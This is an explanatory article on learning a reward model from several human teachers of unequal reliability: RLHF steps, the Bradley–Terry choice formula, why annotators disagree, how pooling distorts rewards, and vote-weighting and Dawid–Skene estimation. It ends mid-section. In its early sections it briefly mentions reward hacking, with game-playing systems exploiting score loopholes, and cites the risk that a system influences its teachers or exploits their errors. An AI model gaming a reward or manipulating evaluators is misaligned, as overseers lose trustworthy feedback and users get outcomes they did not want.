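# Learning a reward from several teachers of unequal expertise and reliability

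## Learning a reward from people's comparisons

In reward learning, a machine learning system works out its goal from the judgements of people, called teachers, instead of receiving it from a programmer. The system builds a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how good it is, and then trains to reach outcomes with high numbers. Chatbot developers rely heavily on this technique. They collect answers from dozens or thousands of teachers, who differ in knowledge and care, and usually treat all the answers as if they came from one person. Researchers who study learning from several teachers examine what a system gains by estimating how reliable each teacher is, and on which questions, and by choosing whom to ask.

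Developers turn to people because a reward function is hard to write by hand. Winning a board game is easy to define. It is harder to define the right reward for a household robot or for a car in busy city traffic, two examples from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which machine learning experts struggled to write an objective that produces walking on two legs. A careless objective can also do harm, because a system in training finds whatever loophole earns a high score, which researchers call reward hacking. The survey mentions game-playing systems that piled up intermediate points without ever reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid penalties.

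### From a comparison to a trained system

One way a teacher can convey a goal is to demonstrate the task and let the system infer what the demonstrator was after. Kaufmann and colleagues list the drawbacks: demonstrations are generally consistent with more than one reward, good ones may be unavailable, the system has trouble surpassing its demonstrator, and people often do not behave as they would want a machine to behave. Another way is to rate each output. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked for ratings from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice between outputs, but they found it difficult to gauge how well an annotator was rating and dropped the ratings.

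The usual method is pairwise comparison, in which the teacher sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a Reddit post by a young man who wants tips for a first date at the beach. One machine-written summary mentions that he is nervous and will cycle there, and another leaves both facts out. A reader can choose between the two without being able to define a good summary.

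Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the loop that turns such choices into a trained system. Stiennon and colleagues, who worked at the AI developer OpenAI, ran it in three steps:

1. They took summaries of Reddit posts from several sources, including the current model and the people who wrote the posts, and sent pairs of them to paid annotators.
2. From the annotators' choices they trained a reward model, a neural network that takes in a post and a summary and puts out a single number, higher for the kind of summary that annotators prefer.
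3. They trained the summarising model by trial and error: it wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring summaries more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point, into text unlike anything the reward model had met.

Annotators can then compare the improved model's summaries, and the loop starts again. The team released a dataset of about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this loop to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries.

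Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same loop to general instructions with a team of about 40 contractors, and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. To save time, they had each annotator rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons, all from one person and far from independent. When the team simply shuffled these comparisons into the data, the reward model fitted its training answers too closely. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it was trained from, 85% of the time.

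Researchers still disagree about how far learning from comparisons solves the problems with hand-written objectives. Kaufmann and colleagues report pitfalls raised in this debate, including that a system might influence its teachers to give feedback that is easier to satisfy, or learn to exploit errors in their judgement. The second pitfall matters when choosing teachers, because a reward model learns the mistakes in the answers it is trained on.

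### The choice formula

To get from choices to numbers, a learner needs some model of how teachers choose. Early work assumed that they always pick the option with the higher reward. Real people slip, above all when the options are close, so most researchers now assume a Boltzmann-rational teacher, who picks the better option more often the larger the reward gap, meaning the difference in reward between the two. If R(i) and R(j) are the rewards of options i and j, the teacher picks i with probability

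P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(i) − R(j))))

The teacher's rationality parameter, β, sets the slope of the curve, which is how sharply the teacher's choices follow the reward gap. With β at 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. When the reward gap is 1, a teacher with a β of 0.2 picks the better option 55% of the time, compared with 73% for a β of 1 and 95% for a β of 3. A teacher with a β of 0 is guessing, and one with a negative β usually picks the worse option. At the same reward gap, a teacher with a β of −1 picks the better option only 27% of the time.

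How often the teacher picks the better option, by reward gap and β:

| Reward gap | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51% | 55% | 65% |
| 1 | 55% | 73% | 95% |
| 5 | 73% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The 55% and the 73% each appear twice in the table because β and the gap enter the formula only as a product. A teacher with a β of 0.2 who faces a gap of 5 behaves like a teacher with a β of 1 who faces a gap of 1. If someone doubled every reward and halved β, no number of answers would reveal the change. A teacher's percentage of correct answers also depends on the questions as well as the teacher, since easier questions raise it.

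The usual solution is to set β to 1 and let the scale of the rewards account for its actual value. With one teacher, this only fixes the unit in which the rewards are measured. It doesn't work for two teachers with different values of β, because a single reward scale cannot account for both.

The learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward numbers that make the teachers' actual answers as probable as possible. Suppose a teacher compares A with B a hundred times and picks A 73 times. The fitted reward gap between A and B depends on the β the learner assumes for that teacher, so a wrong β produces a wrong reward. With a β of 1, the gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. If the learner assumes a more reliable teacher, with a β of 3, the gap is 0.33. With a β of 0.2, it is about 5.

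In practice nobody asks about the same pair a hundred times, so Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues use a neural network to compute the rewards, which lets what it learns from one pair carry over to similar ones. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. If the network scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, the penalty is 0.31, and if it scores it 1 point below, the penalty is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty, which is maximum likelihood estimation. The penalty depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. Both teams therefore shifted the scores so that human-written texts averaged zero.

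There is some evidence that the logistic curve fits. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorted comparisons by the difference between the two scores and counted how often their reward model ranked the crowdworkers' choice higher. For a model trained only on judgements of helpfulness, the results followed the curve closely. A model also trained on judgements of harmfulness was slightly underconfident. These results give some support for the curve across the crowd as a whole, but they do not test whether any single crowdworker follows it, or whether all crowdworkers follow the same one.

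### One teacher in the formula, many in the data

The formula has one R and one β, and developers apply it to everyone's answers at once. The learner therefore treats feedback from a large, mixed group as if it came from one person with a fixed amount of noise. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) call this the single-teacher assumption and say that almost all deployed systems rely on it. Fitting one reward to everyone's answers is called pooling. Bai and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic gave every comparison in their dataset equal weight, whoever had made it.

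The assumption combines two claims, that all teachers judge by the same reward function and that they are equally good at it. Most research on multiple teachers drops only the second claim and keeps the first, which is known as the shared-reward assumption.

To argue against assuming a single teacher, Freedman and colleagues cite three early language-model projects in which people disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons. These figures are dated, coming from 2020 to 2022, and do not all measure the same thing. In the project by Stiennon and colleagues, annotators disagreed with the researchers on 23% of comparisons. In the one by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers disagreed with the researchers on about 37%. Bai and colleagues considered this level of agreement poor, since guessing would give 50%. The 27% from Ouyang and colleagues is the rate at which annotators disagreed with one another. In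 an older project by Ziegler and colleagues, people chose the best of four texts, so guessing would give 25% agreement. Researchers and annotators agreed on 38% of the Reddit summaries.

Careless or untrained annotators can hardly explain all the disagreement in people's comparisons. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, give or take four points, which was no more often than the annotators agreed with them. Ouyang and colleagues gave their annotators a screening test, then hired a second group without one. The second group agreed among themselves slightly more often than the first (77%, against 73%).

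The projects also had different ideas of what makes a good teacher. Stiennon and colleagues trained annotators to agree with the researchers. Bai and colleagues looked at roughly 20 crowdworkers, who together had produced about 80% of the data at that point, and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who write well also judge well. They did not select for agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) interprets Bai and colleagues' approach as treating annotators as sources of evidence, chosen for their skill in thinking about complex questions.

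Since then developers have added paid specialists to the crowd. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA built with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. General annotators handled a little under half of it. The rest required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for languages other than English. Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues add that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also still hire human specialists, even though they have the strongest models.

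The team reports very high agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This figure is hard to compare with the older ones because the team kept only the three judgements of each pair that agreed most with one another, and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart. This filtering accounts for some of the high agreement.

Specialists earn more than other contractors for producing training data. Simple tasks in the industry pay $12 to $25 an hour, while work for licensed professionals in medicine, law or finance pays $75 to $200. These figures were compiled by Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, and appear in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article in the Swedish business outlet Dagens PS. By August 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's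 *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The pay covers more than comparisons, since many contractors write difficult problems and correct the answers. Still, a developer who can buy several ordinary judgements for the price of one expert's has a practical reason to know what each kind is worth.

Modelling judges individually is much older than chatbots. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate individual clinicians' error rates from their conflicting assessments of the same patients. In 2013 Xi Chen and colleagues did something similar for crowdsourced ranking, estimating each worker's reliability along with the order of the items. In *The Expertise Problem* (2022), Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave that name to the difficulty of learning from teachers whose reliability also changes with the question. In 2023 Barnett and colleagues worked out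 how a learner could pick the most informative teacher for its next question. Freedman and colleagues added the decision of when to ask at all in their work on active teacher selection, first posted the same year and followed by a journal version in 2026.

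## Why teachers disagree, and what pooling does to their answers

When two teachers pick opposite options, a learner that pools their answers treats the disagreement as noise, which more answers will average out. That works if one of them simply slipped. It fails if most teachers lack the same fact, or if the two people want different things. Disagreement has at least five sources:

- A random slip: the teacher can tell which option is better but picks the other by chance, usually from haste or because the options are close.
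- Missing knowledge: the teacher wants the right outcome but lacks a fact that matters, or believes something false.
- Systematic error or hostility: the teacher picks the worse option in a regular way, because of a bias or a wish to mislead the learner.
- A different reading: the teacher answers a different question from the one the developer meant to ask.
- A divergent preference: both teachers understand the question and make no mistake, but they want different things.

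*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into only two classes: noise, which includes inattention and unclear guidelines, and signal, which comes from people's beliefs and experience. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts disagreement by whether it arises from the material, the task or the annotators. The advantage of five classes is that a developer can try to tell them apart by repeating the question, giving the teacher more information, and asking other people.

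| Source | Same question again | More information | Other teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Answer sometimes changes, mostly on close pairs | Little change | Most pick the better option |
| Missing knowledge | Same answer if the teacher holds a false belief, varying guesses otherwise | Answer changes | Informed teachers disagree, and teachers with the same false belief make the same mistake |
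| Systematic error or hostility | Same answer | Little change, though a warning about the bias may help an honest teacher | Careful teachers disagree, and teachers with the same bias agree |
| Different reading | Same answer | Facts change little, but a clearer question changes the answer | Answers split by reading |
| Divergent preference | Same answer | No change | Answers split by what people want |

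### Unstable answers and stable ones

Asking teachers the same question twice mainly reveals their slips. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. A teacher who picks the better of two responses 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would also make the same choice twice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Consistency was low where people had at first called one response only slightly better, as the Boltzmann formula predicts for small reward gaps. The sample is small, but the inconsistency led the researchers to test their models only on pairs in which someone had called one response much better.

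Some answers are so unstable that there may be no preference behind them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. One person had rated the same stock greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the formula, this person has a reward gap of about zero and is guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues object to treating such ratings as ordinary noise. Someone who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference that a learner can use, but the person rating the greeting has no preference to learn. The distinction matters little when each question has many answers, because a learner given enough guesses will correctly infer a gap of zero. With one answer per question, the learner may mistake a guess for a preference.

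Unstable answers may also lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's ratings of similar prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings for prompts. The less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Leaving out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistency is error, averaging over everyone produces a more permissive system. Part of the pattern could be an artefact of the scale, though, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

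The four sources of disagreement other than slips can all produce the same answer every time, so a consistent teacher is not necessarily a reliable one. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both will pass a consistency check. For *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), people judged how one sentence bears on the truth of another and explained their answers. The explanations showed that they had often judged different points in the same text. Some requests also have more than one reasonable reading. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a user who told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database software. One response described the server's strengths, and the other imitated its command line and waited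 for input.

Choices alone may not be enough to tell a hostile teacher from one with different preferences. In the Boltzmann formula, a teacher with a β of −1 who judges by a reward R makes the same choices as a teacher with a β of 1 who judges by −R. People who aren't hostile can also misreport their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooling gives annotators an incentive to do this to shift the learned model toward what they prefer.

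Zhang and colleagues tried to establish how common the different causes are. They used two datasets with several judgements of each pair, MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, and found that annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% and 24% of pairs. This count leaves out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and listed the likely causes, often several for one pair:

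| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the responses | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response, which annotators may miss or weigh differently | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without repeating the questions. A difference in length, for example, does not prove that annotators disagreed because of their taste in length. Their filter also removed many close pairs, where mistakes are most common. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how annotators read the responses they compare, treats it as difficult to tell whether a disagreement stems from differing opinions, low confidence or uneven quality of work.

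### A patient and a doctor

The definitions are harder to apply when two teachers have different stakes in the answer. Suppose a health chatbot has drafted two replies to a patient who has found a lump. One only reassures the patient that most lumps are harmless and that worrying won't help. The other also gives the chance that this lump is cancer and advises having it examined within two weeks. The patient prefers the reassuring reply, and the doctor prefers the accurate one.

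If the patient makes the same choice a week later, the choice was probably not a slip. The developer can then explain that the reassuring reply leaves out a real risk and that delay could make treatment harder. If the patient now changes their choice, they were missing knowledge. The doctor may be missing some too, such as that the patient has already booked an examination and only wants to sleep until then.

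A patient who does not switch may be answering a different question from the doctor. An instruction to pick the better response could mean the reply the patient would rather receive tonight or the one that would leave the patient better off in a year. If the patient and the doctor agree once the developer specifies the second meaning, they had read the instruction differently.

Suppose they still disagree. The patient knows there is a risk, understands the question and would rather not hear the odds. That is a divergent preference, unless the patient is making a systematic error, such as giving tonight's fear more weight than next year's health. Preferences and errors of this kind look alike in the data. One way to separate them is to ask whether the patient, looking back calmly, would stand by the choice. A patient who has regretted the same choice every time before is probably making an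 error. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that if nobody asks, a health assistant can learn to give answers that comfort patients in the moment at the expense of what helps them over time.

The information check also has a flaw in this case. If the developer explains the exact odds to find out whether the patient wants to know them, the patient can no longer choose not to know. The developer could ask in general terms, before anything is wrong, whether the patient would want reassurance that left out a serious risk. But people may answer that question differently once they have found a lump.

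Whether the shared-reward assumption is reasonable depends on what the developer wants the system to learn. It is reasonable if the goal is the patient's health, because the patient and the doctor are judging the same thing and the doctor probably judges it better. If the goal is a conversation the patient is glad to have had, the patient is the authority and the doctor has to guess what the patient would value.

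### Teachers who misjudge the learner

A teacher can know the subject well but not the system that will learn from the answer. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can reach its destination by a short route along a cliff or a longer one well away from it. A teacher who expects the car to drive perfectly picks the short route. If the trained car drives imperfectly, that answer can send it over the cliff. Everyone wants the car to arrive safely, so the reward is shared, and the teacher's mistake is the belief that the car will drive perfectly.

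To test whether such beliefs change people's answers, the researchers recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a video of a self-driving car that obeyed the law and overtook safely, another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of simulated driving clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, for instance by staying behind a slow vehicle instead of overtaking it.

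After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers removed eight at random to leave 46 in each of the three groups. They averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extreme confidence. The groups differed (p = 0.033), and people who had seen the crashes leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we pair people at random from these two groups, the person who saw the crashes is the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw the good driving. The control group did not differ significantly from either.

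The experiment is good evidence that beliefs about the learner can shift answers, at least confident ones. It doesn't show which group gave more useful answers, because the researchers did not train a car on them. They estimated the harm from wrong beliefs in a separate simulation, in which an agent crossed a seven-by-seven grid with one goal and two cliff squares. The agent moved at random some fraction of the time, and simulated teachers compared routes using an assumed value for that fraction, which could be wrong.

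When the agent never moved at random, teachers who knew this produced an average score of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for teachers who assumed it moved at random half the time. When the agent did move at random half the time, teachers who knew this produced −7.4. Teachers who assumed perfect control produced −8.5, because their agent learned to walk beside the cliffs and often fell off. But when 10% of moves were random, teachers who assumed perfect control produced a higher score (3.1) than teachers who knew the true rate (1.5).

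### Pooling teachers who share one reward

Pooling distorts the learned reward even if every disagreement is a random error. Suppose two teachers judge by the same reward, one with a β of 0.2 and the other with a β of 3, and each gives half the answers about every pair. When the reward gap is 1, they pick the better option 55% and 95% of the time, so 75% of the pooled answers are correct. A learner that assumes one teacher with a β of 1 infers a gap of ln(0.751/0.249), or 1.11, which is close to the truth. When the gap is 2, the teachers pick the better option 60% and 99.8% of the time, so 80% of the pooled answers are correct and the learner infers a gap of only 1.37.

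| True reward gap | Better option chosen, both teachers pooled | Gap the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.71 |
| 1 | 75% | 1.11 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.37 |
| 5 | 87% | 1.86 |

Pooling shrinks large differences because the careful teacher is already right nearly every time at a gap of 1. Any further rise in the pooled percentage comes almost entirely from the careless teacher, who improves slowly as the gap grows.

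This matters when a system weighs risks. Suppose it must choose between a certain loss of 1 unit of reward and a gamble with a 30% chance of losing 5. The certain loss is better, since the gamble loses 1.5 on average. But a learner that has inferred both losses from pooled comparisons with the no-loss outcome estimates the 1-unit loss at 1.11 and the 5-unit loss at 1.86. It calculates the gamble's average loss as 0.3 × 1.86, or 0.56, so it takes the gamble.

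Choosing a different β for the imaginary single teacher does not help, because no value fits the pooled answers. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Boltzmann teacher cannot in general reproduce a mixture of them. Suppose three options, X, Y and Z, have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If the answers came from a single teacher, the reward gaps inferred from them would add up. The pooled answers imply a gap of 1.11 between X and Y and the same gap between Y and Z, so the gap between X and Z should be 2.21 and the teachers should pick X over Z 90% of the time, but they pick it only 80% of the time.

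The proof by Shirali and colleagues turns this into a general test. The test compares the product of the probabilities of picking X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X with the product for the opposite choices, Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. For a single Boltzmann teacher the two products are always equal, whatever the rewards and β. For the pooled answers of the two teachers in the example, they are 0.114 and 0.049. Shirali and colleagues wrote the proof for groups of people with different reward functions, but it also covers differences in β, because tripling β has the same effect as tripling every reward. Freedman and colleagues cite the result as a reason to model teachers individually.

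A learner that assumes a single teacher cannot fit the pooled answers exactly. If the two teachers compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit spaces X, Y and Z 0.86 apart. It underestimates how often the teachers choose the higher-ranked of two neighbouring options (70% predicted, 75% actual) and overestimates how often they choose X over Z (85% predicted, 80% actual).

Pooling distorts the spacing between rewards but keeps the options in the correct order if all teachers share one reward, nobody's β is negative, and chance decides who answers which question. Shirali and colleagues, building on Siththaranjan and colleagues, show that with plenty of data a pooled fit ranks options by their Borda count, which is how often an option beats an alternative drawn at random from the dataset. Under those conditions, an option with a higher reward wins more often, so it also ranks higher.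 When teachers want different things, the ranking can change depending on which alternatives are in the dataset.

### When different teachers answer different questions

The ranking is no longer guaranteed to be correct when the choice of teacher depends on the question. Suppose, for example, that the true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for C and 0 for B. The teacher with a β of 0.2 compares A with B, the teacher with a β of 3 compares A with C, and nobody compares B with C.

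The careless teacher picks A over B only 60% of the time, although the reward gap is 2, while the careful teacher picks A over C 95% of the time with a gap of just 1. A learner that assumes a β of 1 for both teachers infers that A beats B by 0.4 and C by 3, so it ranks B above C by 2.6, when C is actually better by 1. More answers of the same kind make the learner more certain of the wrong order.

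| Comparison | Teacher's β | A chosen | Inferred gap with β = 1 | Inferred gap with the teacher's own β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0.2 | 60% | 0.4 | 2 |
| A with C | 3 | 95% | 3 | 1 |

Dividing each inferred gap by the correct β recovers the true rewards. Assigning teachers to questions at random would also have kept C above B. If each teacher had answered half the questions about each pair, the learner would have inferred gaps of 1.37 and 1.11.

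Developers do match teachers to questions, as NVIDIA did with its specialists. Each response in such a dataset is compared only with another response to the same prompt, so a reversal as stark as the one above is less likely. Instead, the reward model probably gives too much weight to the qualities that careful teachers judged and too little to those that careless teachers judged.

*MixDPO* (2026) treats β as a random quantity that varies across the population, without tracking who gave each answer. The usual single β is the special case with no spread. This can account for the compressed gaps, since the model allows for a mixture of careful and careless answers. It does not help when the choice of teacher depends on the question. Given the correct half-and-half mixture of β = 0.2 and β = 3, it would infer that A beats B by 0.26 and C by about 11, which is a worse error than before. Getting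 the order right requires knowing which teacher gave which answer.

Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual kinds of estimator cannot determine how much the reward gap varies from person to person if the answers are anonymous, however many there are. Pairs of answers from the same person are enough to estimate it approximately, so labelling each teacher's answers with a pseudonym would suffice. For instance, if 75% of answers are correct at a gap of 1, every teacher may be right 75% of the time, or half may be right 55% of the time and the other half 95%. Single answers look the same in both cases, but if each teacher answers twice, independently, both answers will be correct 56% of the time in the uniform group and 60% in the mixed one.

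## Estimating each teacher's reliability

A learner that knows who gave each answer can give reliable teachers more weight. The best weights are easiest to find when every question has two possible answers, the teachers answer independently, and the learner already knows how often each teacher is right. But the learner rarely knows this in advance, and usually has to estimate it from the same answers it is trying to learn from.

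### When reliability is known

Suppose that X and Y are equally likely to be the right answer, and a teacher with an accuracy of 0.9 picks X. This teacher picks X 90% of the time when X is right and 10% of the time when Y is right, so the pick makes X nine times as likely as Y. For a teacher with accuracy p, the factor is p/(1 − p). A teacher who picks Y divides the odds of X by their own factor. Because the teachers answer independently, the learner can multiply the factors together or, more conveniently, add up their logarithms. Each teacher's vote therefore has the weight

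w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total wins. No other way of combining the votes is right more often, because this rule always picks the answer that is more probable given everyone's vote.

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied this problem for groups whose members have different abilities but identical objectives, which amounts to the shared-reward assumption. Their example is three department heads who manage a firm. Shapley and Grofman derived the same weights in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*. If X was more likely than Y before the teachers voted, the learner adds the logarithm of those odds to the total for X, as if one more teacher had voted for it.

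| Accuracy | Weight | Teachers with accuracy 0.6 who can outvote this one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 12 |

Five teachers with an accuracy of 0.6 have a combined weight of 2.03, which is less than the 2.20 of one teacher with an accuracy of 0.9. Six have a combined weight of 2.43, enough to outvote the stronger teacher. When all six disagree with the stronger teacher, they are right only 56% of the time.

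Six weaker teachers are still less useful than one strong one, because all six have to agree, and they give the same answer only 5% of the time. If such teachers decide by simple majority, it takes about 40 of them to be right as often as the strong teacher.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, states that if voters are independent and each is right with the same probability, above one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. With voters who are right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. The theorem applies to simple majority voting, which is equivalent to the log-odds rule when all voters are equally accurate.

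When teachers differ in accuracy, a simple majority can do worse than the best teacher alone. If three teachers have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the majority is right 79% of the time and the best teacher 90%. Under the log-odds rule the best teacher always decides, because that teacher's weight is 2.20 and the other two have a combined weight of 0.81. If the weaker two had accuracies of 0.8, their combined weight would be 2.77, and a simple majority would be the best rule, right 93% of the time. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives the general conditions under which the two rules coincide.

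The weights rise steeply as accuracy approaches 1, so overestimating a teacher's accuracy can be a serious mistake. Suppose a learner believes that a teacher's accuracy is 0.99 when it is really 0.9. The learner will let this teacher overrule eleven others who all disagree and each have an accuracy of 0.6, although the eleven are right in 91% of such splits. The learner makes a similar error if it treats the teachers' mistakes as independent when they aren't. For example, ten people who rely on the same web page supply little more evidence than one of them would.

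### Testing teachers with gold questions

*Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability* (Berend and Sapir) calls the assumption that everyone's competence is known very restrictive. The most direct way to measure competence is to test the teachers with gold questions, whose right answers the developer already knows. The developer mixes these in with the real questions and uses each teacher's score as an estimate of p. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as the default on many crowdsourcing platforms, but argues that gold questions are often unavailable and that answering them can be inefficient and costly.

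Short tests give rough estimates. A teacher with an accuracy of 75% who answers 20 gold questions will typically score between 65% and 85%, and the corresponding weights run from 0.62 to 1.73. Halving that range of scores requires four times as many questions. A teacher with an accuracy of 90% has a 12% chance of getting all 20 right, in which case the formula gives an infinite weight. A common remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every teacher's score. A perfect 20 then becomes 21 out of 22, with a weight of 3.04.

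Testing every teacher with gold questions, which have known answers, requires more labelling as the number of teachers grows. In one dataset that Shejole and colleagues use, 4,091 workers each made about 61 judgements about which of two photographed people was older, for a total of 250,249. Asking each worker twenty gold questions would require about 82,000 answers, a third as many as the dataset contains.

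Workers on that dataset were removed if they failed gold questions, which were pairs with a large difference in age. Easy questions like these identify people who click at random, but they hardly distinguish a good teacher from an excellent one. In the Boltzmann formula, teachers with a β of 1 and a β of 3 both get at least 99% right when the reward gap is 5.

Gold questions are also harder to write when the right answer is a matter of judgement. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers, for example, agreed with each other 73% of the time, which implies that each was right about 84% of the time if their errors were independent and equally common. A perfect teacher marked against one researcher's answers would then score only about 84% and get a weight of 1.65.

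### Scoring teachers against one another

Dawid and Skene's method from 1979 doesn't need gold questions. It needs several teachers to answer the same questions, so that the learner can score each teacher against the others. Suppose five teachers each say whether the left (L) or right (R) response is better on six questions:

| Question | Ana | Ben | Cora | Dev | Eli | First guess | After one round |
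|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | L | R | R | L | L, 60% | L, 73% |
| 2 | R | R | R | R | L | R, 80% | R, 92% |
| 3 | L | L | R | L | L | L, 80% | L, 92% |
| 4 | R | R | R | L | L | R, 60% | R, 73% |
| 5 | L | L | L | L | L | L, 100% | L, 96% |
| 6 | R | R | L | L | L | L, 60% | R, 55% |

In a simple version of the method, which gives each teacher a single accuracy, one round has three steps:

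1. Guess the answers. The learner begins by trusting everyone equally, so the probability of an answer is its share of the votes. On question 6, L has a probability of 60% and R has 40%.
2. Score the teachers. A teacher's estimated accuracy is the average probability of the answers they gave. Ana's six answers have probabilities of 60%, 80%, 80%, 60%, 100% and 40%, which average 70%. Ben gave the same answers and also gets 70%. Dev gets 67%, and Cora and Eli get 60% each.
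3. Reweight the votes. The log-odds formula gives Ana and Ben weights of 0.85, Dev 0.69, and Cora and Eli 0.41. The learner counts the votes again with these weights and turns each total back into a probability.

On question 6, Ana and Ben now have a combined weight of about 1.7, compared with 1.5 for the other three, so the learner switches from L to R. Cora, Dev and Eli had each disagreed with the majority twice on the first five questions, while Ana and Ben never had. The next round uses the new probabilities as its first guess. After this second round, Ana and Ben have an estimated accuracy of 80%, and the probability of R on question 6 is 84%.

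If the learner continues, the estimates for Ana and Ben approach 100% and those for the other three approach 50%. Six questions can't justify that much certainty, so a careful developer would add a prior, such as the imaginary answers described above. The table also can't show whether Ana and Ben agree because they are both right or because they share a mistake.

The full method gives each teacher separate error rates for each possible right answer, instead of a single accuracy. This matters for a clinician who calls nearly every patient healthy, and so is almost always right about healthy patients and almost always wrong about sick ones. The method also estimates how common each right answer is.

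Statisticians call this kind of alternation expectation–maximisation (EM). No round can make the observed answers less probable under the model, and the estimates eventually settle. They may settle on a solution that is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall, so the result can depend on the first guess.

### Two ways to be unreliable

To learn from comparisons, researchers estimate a reward for each option and the reliability of each teacher, instead of using the method above to estimate the right answer to each pair separately. The 9,150 photographs in the age dataset form almost 42 million pairs, and the workers compared only a tiny fraction of them, so separate estimates would leave out most pairs. They would also throw away information, because A should beat C if A beats B and B beats C. Researchers disagree about how an unreliable teacher behaves.

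In Crowd-BT, the model that Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed, the teacher first forms a judgement that follows the Bradley–Terry curve. The teacher then reports this judgement with probability η and reports the opposite otherwise:

P(i over j) = η σ(R(i) − R(j)) + (1 − η) σ(R(j) − R(i))

Here σ(x) is the logistic curve, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). A teacher with η = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry curve exactly, and one with η = 0.5 chooses at random.

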